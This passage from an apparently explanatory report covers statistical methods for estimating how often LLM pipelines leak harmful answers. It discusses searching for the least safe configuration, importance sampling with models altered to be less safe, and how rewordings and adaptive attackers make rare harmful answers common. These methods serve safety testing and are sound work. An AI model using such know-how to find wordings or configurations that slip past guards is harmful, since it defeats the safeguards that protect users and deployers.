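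If the predictions average 2% and the sampled configurations leak 3 points more than predicted on average, the estimate is 5%. The estimate stays accurate when every prediction is too low by the same amount, but it becomes less precise as the errors vary more. In the example with 40 configurations of 100 prompts, predictions whose errors had a standard deviation of 2 points instead of 4 would reduce the standard error from 0.72 to 0.46. If the errors varied more than the leak rates, the estimate would be worse than a simple average of the measured rates.

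In the retrieval experiment by An and colleagues, forecasts made from the two component scores were often far off, but their errors had a standard deviation of about 6 points across the eleven models, compared with 13 for the rates of unsafe answers. The forecasts were too inaccurate to replace testing, but they could still have made a sample of models much more informative. Most of that gain comes from the three least safe models, however. Among the other eight, the standard deviations were 4.2 points for the errors and 4.7 for the rates, so the forecasts would have helped very little.

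### Using the same prompts in every configuration

Using fresh prompts for each configuration gives a better estimate of the average, but reusing the same prompts is better for comparing configurations. Suppose an old and a new configuration are tested on the same 400 prompts. Both leak on 15, only the old one leaks on 5 others, and only the new one leaks on 13 others. Their leak rates are 5% and 7%. Because the 15 shared leaks cancel out, the standard error of the difference is 1.1 percentage points. With separate sets of 400 prompts, it would be 1.7.

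Using the same prompts for every configuration makes the average leak rate less certain, because an unusually hard or easy set affects them all in the same way. Suppose a prompt's leak rate, averaged over all configurations, varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 10 points. Running the same 100 prompts on 40 configurations would then give a standard error of 1.2 points, compared with 0.7 if each configuration had fresh prompts. Testing more configurations on those 100 prompts would hardly reduce the error.

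*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), from the US standards institute NIST, makes a related distinction between accuracy on a particular benchmark and accuracy on the wider range of questions that the benchmark represents. If the company cares only about those 100 prompts, their difficulty adds no uncertainty. But it nearly always wants to know about requests that nobody has sent yet.

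### Models that share information between configurations

Testing every configuration on every prompt fills a large table of results. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, showed how to estimate such a table from a small part of it. Their method, PromptEval, covers one model with many prompt templates. It gives each template i a quality θᵢ and each question j a difficulty βⱼ, and the probability of a correct answer is

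$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \beta_j)}}$$

The method assigns each test to a template with the fewest results so far, paired with a question that has also had few. Once θ and β are fitted to the observed results, the formula fills in the missing cells. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, the method could estimate the distribution of accuracy across 100 templates with about as many tests as it takes to evaluate two templates in full. The median was easy to estimate, but the best and worst templates needed more data. This limits the method's use for safety, where the worst templates matter most.

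A pipeline version would predict each configuration's leaks instead of each template's correct answers. It could build each configuration's value from effects for its model, retriever, template and guards, plus a deviation for that combination. Nobody appears to have published such a model for the leak rates of whole pipelines. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a related framework from UK AISI for analysing evaluation results, uses hierarchical models, which estimate each group's result partly from the results of similar groups. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues recommend these models even for evaluations with fewer than 20 results each.

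This sharing can improve an estimate, but it can also hide a real failure. Suppose leak rates average 5% with a standard deviation of 4 points, as before, and one configuration leaks on 4 of 20 prompts. A typical hierarchical model gives the observed 20% a weight of 0.41 and the overall average the rest, for an estimate of 11%. If the configuration is ordinary and leaked more than usual by chance, 11% is a better estimate than 20%. But if one of its guards has crashed, the true rate may well be 20%, about twice the estimate. With 200 prompts and the same observed rate, the estimate would be 18%.

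For a configuration that nobody has tested, there are no data to estimate the deviation, so the model's prediction uses only the separate component effects. This assumes additivity, which failed in several of the experiments on prompts and guards. Testers can check the assumption by leaving some measured configurations out of the fit and comparing their predicted scores with the measured ones. Luettgau and colleagues also warn that their method needs more checking than conventional tests, to confirm that the computation has converged and that the model fits the data.

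Sharing results between configurations is most reliable when they differ only in minor settings. Zhang and colleagues applied a statistical model similar to PromptEval's to jailbreak results and compared each language model's results under different generation settings. For nine of the models, the overall jailbreak success rate differed by less than 1.5 points between settings. The verdicts on individual prompts agreed only moderately, so a prompt that failed under one setting could succeed under another.

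### Searching for the worst configuration

A surrogate model predicts the results of untested configurations and helps choose which one to test next. In *Faster, Cheaper, Better*, Barker, Bell and colleagues (2025) used this approach, called Bayesian optimisation, to tune retrieval pipelines. They first tested configurations spread across the range and fitted a surrogate to the results. They then used a formula to pick the next configuration, balancing a good predicted result against the chance to learn about a less familiar part of the range, and repeated the cycle. The method found better combinations of cost, speed, helpfulness and "safety" than random choice did.

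"Safety" here meant that the retrieved documents supported the answer, so the experiment did not measure leaks. Four of the six researchers worked for the company whose software did the scoring. The researchers warn that the best configuration for one task may not be the best for another, and the same would apply to the worst configuration.

A deployer looking for unsafe configurations would have the search maximise the leak rate. Finding the worst configuration will probably take longer than finding a good one. *Agentic AutoRAG* (2026) cites an experiment in which about 10 trials matched the accuracy achieved by testing all 162 retrieval configurations. Many of the 162 may have been nearly as good as the best, and 10 random trials have an 80% chance of including one of the top 15%, but only a 6% chance of including the worst. A surrogate improves on those odds only if configurations similar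 to the worst one also do badly, so it can't predict a crash that occurs with only one pair of components.

A search also tends to pick configurations that scored badly by chance. If 40 configurations all have a true leak rate of 5% and each is tested on 100 prompts, there is a 68% chance that at least one leaks 10 times or more. The deployer should therefore retest the apparent worst on new prompts. The average leak rate among the configurations searched would also tend to overestimate the average across all configurations, because the search visits the bad ones more often.

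### Leaks too rare to count directly

Some requests almost never get a harmful answer, yet a widely used system may receive them millions of times. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful questions to five small open models without using jailbreaks. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully in its single default response, but 74.0% at least once in 10,000 random attempts. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%.

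To avoid running 10,000 attempts for each question, they used importance sampling. They made a less safe version of each model by altering its internal activations, collected answers from it, and corrected for how much more likely it was to write each one. If p(y | q) is the original model's probability of answering request q with y, s(y | q) is the altered model's, and h(y) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, then the estimate from k answers is

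$$\hat{r}(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(y_i \mid q)}{s(y_i \mid q)}\, h(y_i)$$

Suppose the original model answers harmfully once in 10,000 attempts and the altered model does so 10% of the time. Of 500 answers from the altered model, about 50 are harmful. If each of these has a weight of 0.001, the estimated rate for the original model is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. Running the original model 500 times would have less than a 5% chance of producing a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues matched the results of ordinary sampling using a tenth to a twentieth of the samples.

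The method fails when the altered model rarely writes some of the harmful answers that the original could give. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this under-coverage. In the example, suppose half of the original's harmful probability belongs to a kind of answer that the altered model gives only once in 100,000 attempts. A sample of 500 will almost always miss it, so the estimate will be half the true rate. If one such answer appears, its weight is 5, and the estimate jumps to over 1%, about a hundred times too high. A tester who sees a few answers with very large weights should not trust the result. Even when all the weights are small, the sample may have missed some kinds of harmful answer.

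Testers also need the model's weights, which rules out most commercial models for outside deployers. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, avoid using the altered model by sampling from the original and periodically shifting effort to partial answers that look likely to turn harmful. Their method still uses the model's internal activations to identify those answers.

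Angell and colleagues tested models without guards, but the formula also works for a pipeline if h(y) is 1 only for harmful answers that pass the output guard. The rest of the pipeline has to handle the altered model's answers as it would the original's. A guard that uses the base model's activations would need the original model's activations, since the alteration might itself trigger the guard.

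### What a random sample cannot say about attackers

Small changes to the wording of a request can make a rare harmful answer common. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the harmful questions in 25 ways each, without trying to defeat any safeguard. For one question, the estimated probability that Llama-3.1-8B would give a harmful answer rose from about 1 in 8 million with the original wording to 28% with the worst rewording.

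They also tried to forecast the worst request in a future batch. If F(τ) is the share of requests whose leak probability is at most τ, the chance that a batch of n random requests includes at least one above τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. If one request in 1,000 has a leak probability above 10%, for example, a batch of 1,000 includes such a request 63% of the time. Their forecasts were accurate on held-out requests. But the split between rewordings was random, so versions of the same question could appear on both sides of it, which made the test easier than forecasting for new questions.

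Attackers choose their requests rather than sending them at random. Suppose one wording in 100,000 gets a harmful answer every time. A test with 3,000 random wordings would find no leaks 97% of the time, and the company could correctly conclude that the average leak rate is probably below 0.1%. An attacker who found such a wording could reuse it with a leak rate of 100%. Attackers also learn from refusals, so their attempts are not independent draws from any fixed distribution. If customers run different configurations, an attacker may also be able to choose the weakest one.

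More random prompts would not solve this, because the bound applies only to requests drawn in the same way as the test prompts. Evidence about attackers has to come from people or programs that attack the assembled pipeline and adapt to its answers. Evaluators can report how much effort these attackers spent, but they can't rule out an attack that takes more effort or a different idea.

### Retesting after a change

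Neumann and Singh, in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, describe how a change can spread through a chain of components. In their example, an employee tells a company's mental-health chatbot that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds recent messages about deadlines, a classifier labels this a crisis, a language model writes a matching reply, and the company ends up with a formal report. Replacing the classifier would change the language model's inputs even if the model itself stayed the same. Neumann and Singh list evaluating system changes as a research direction but do not give a procedure.

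A tester can follow the request through the pipeline and rerun every step whose input could have changed. The table applies if the tester saved the result of each step and the pipeline is the one described at the start, in which the input guard reads only the question.

| Changed component | Results to keep | Results to measure again |
|---|---|---|
| Output guard that only blocks | Everything before it | The new guard's verdicts on stored answers |
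| Input guard that only blocks | Stored answers and verdicts on them, if the model also ran on blocked requests | The new guard's verdicts on stored requests |
| Base model or template | Input guard's verdicts, retrieved documents | Answers and output guard's verdicts |
| Retriever | Input guard's verdicts | Documents, answers and output guard's verdicts |
| Safeguard that rewrites requests | Results from steps before it | Everything after it |

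There are exceptions. A guard that reads the base model's activations needs retesting whenever the model changes, even if it screens the request before the model answers. In a pipeline that repeats a step or sends a blocked request to another model, a change near the end can affect what earlier components receive.

A retest should reuse many of the old prompts, because a paired comparison can detect smaller changes. It should also include some new ones, in case somebody tuned the replacement to the old set. Configurations that don't contain the changed component can keep their old estimates. If the change affects 30% of harmful requests, the new average is 0.7 times the old rate for the unaffected group plus 0.3 times the new rate for the affected group. An error of 1 point in the new rate then moves the overall average by only 0.3 points. A small retest is therefore adequate for the average,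 but the estimate for each affected customer's configuration still has the full 1-point error.

Testers can use the new component's own score to decide where to begin retesting, for instance with the kinds of request on which it does worse than the old one. A better score is not a reason to skip the retest. Neumann and Singh also point out that each party in a supply chain usually sees only the parts it manages, so a deployer may not hear about every change, as with the substituted models Yang recorded. Running a fixed set of prompts through the live pipeline every week would catch large changes, but with 400 prompts, a rise in the leak rate from 5% to 7% could easily be mistaken for chance variation.
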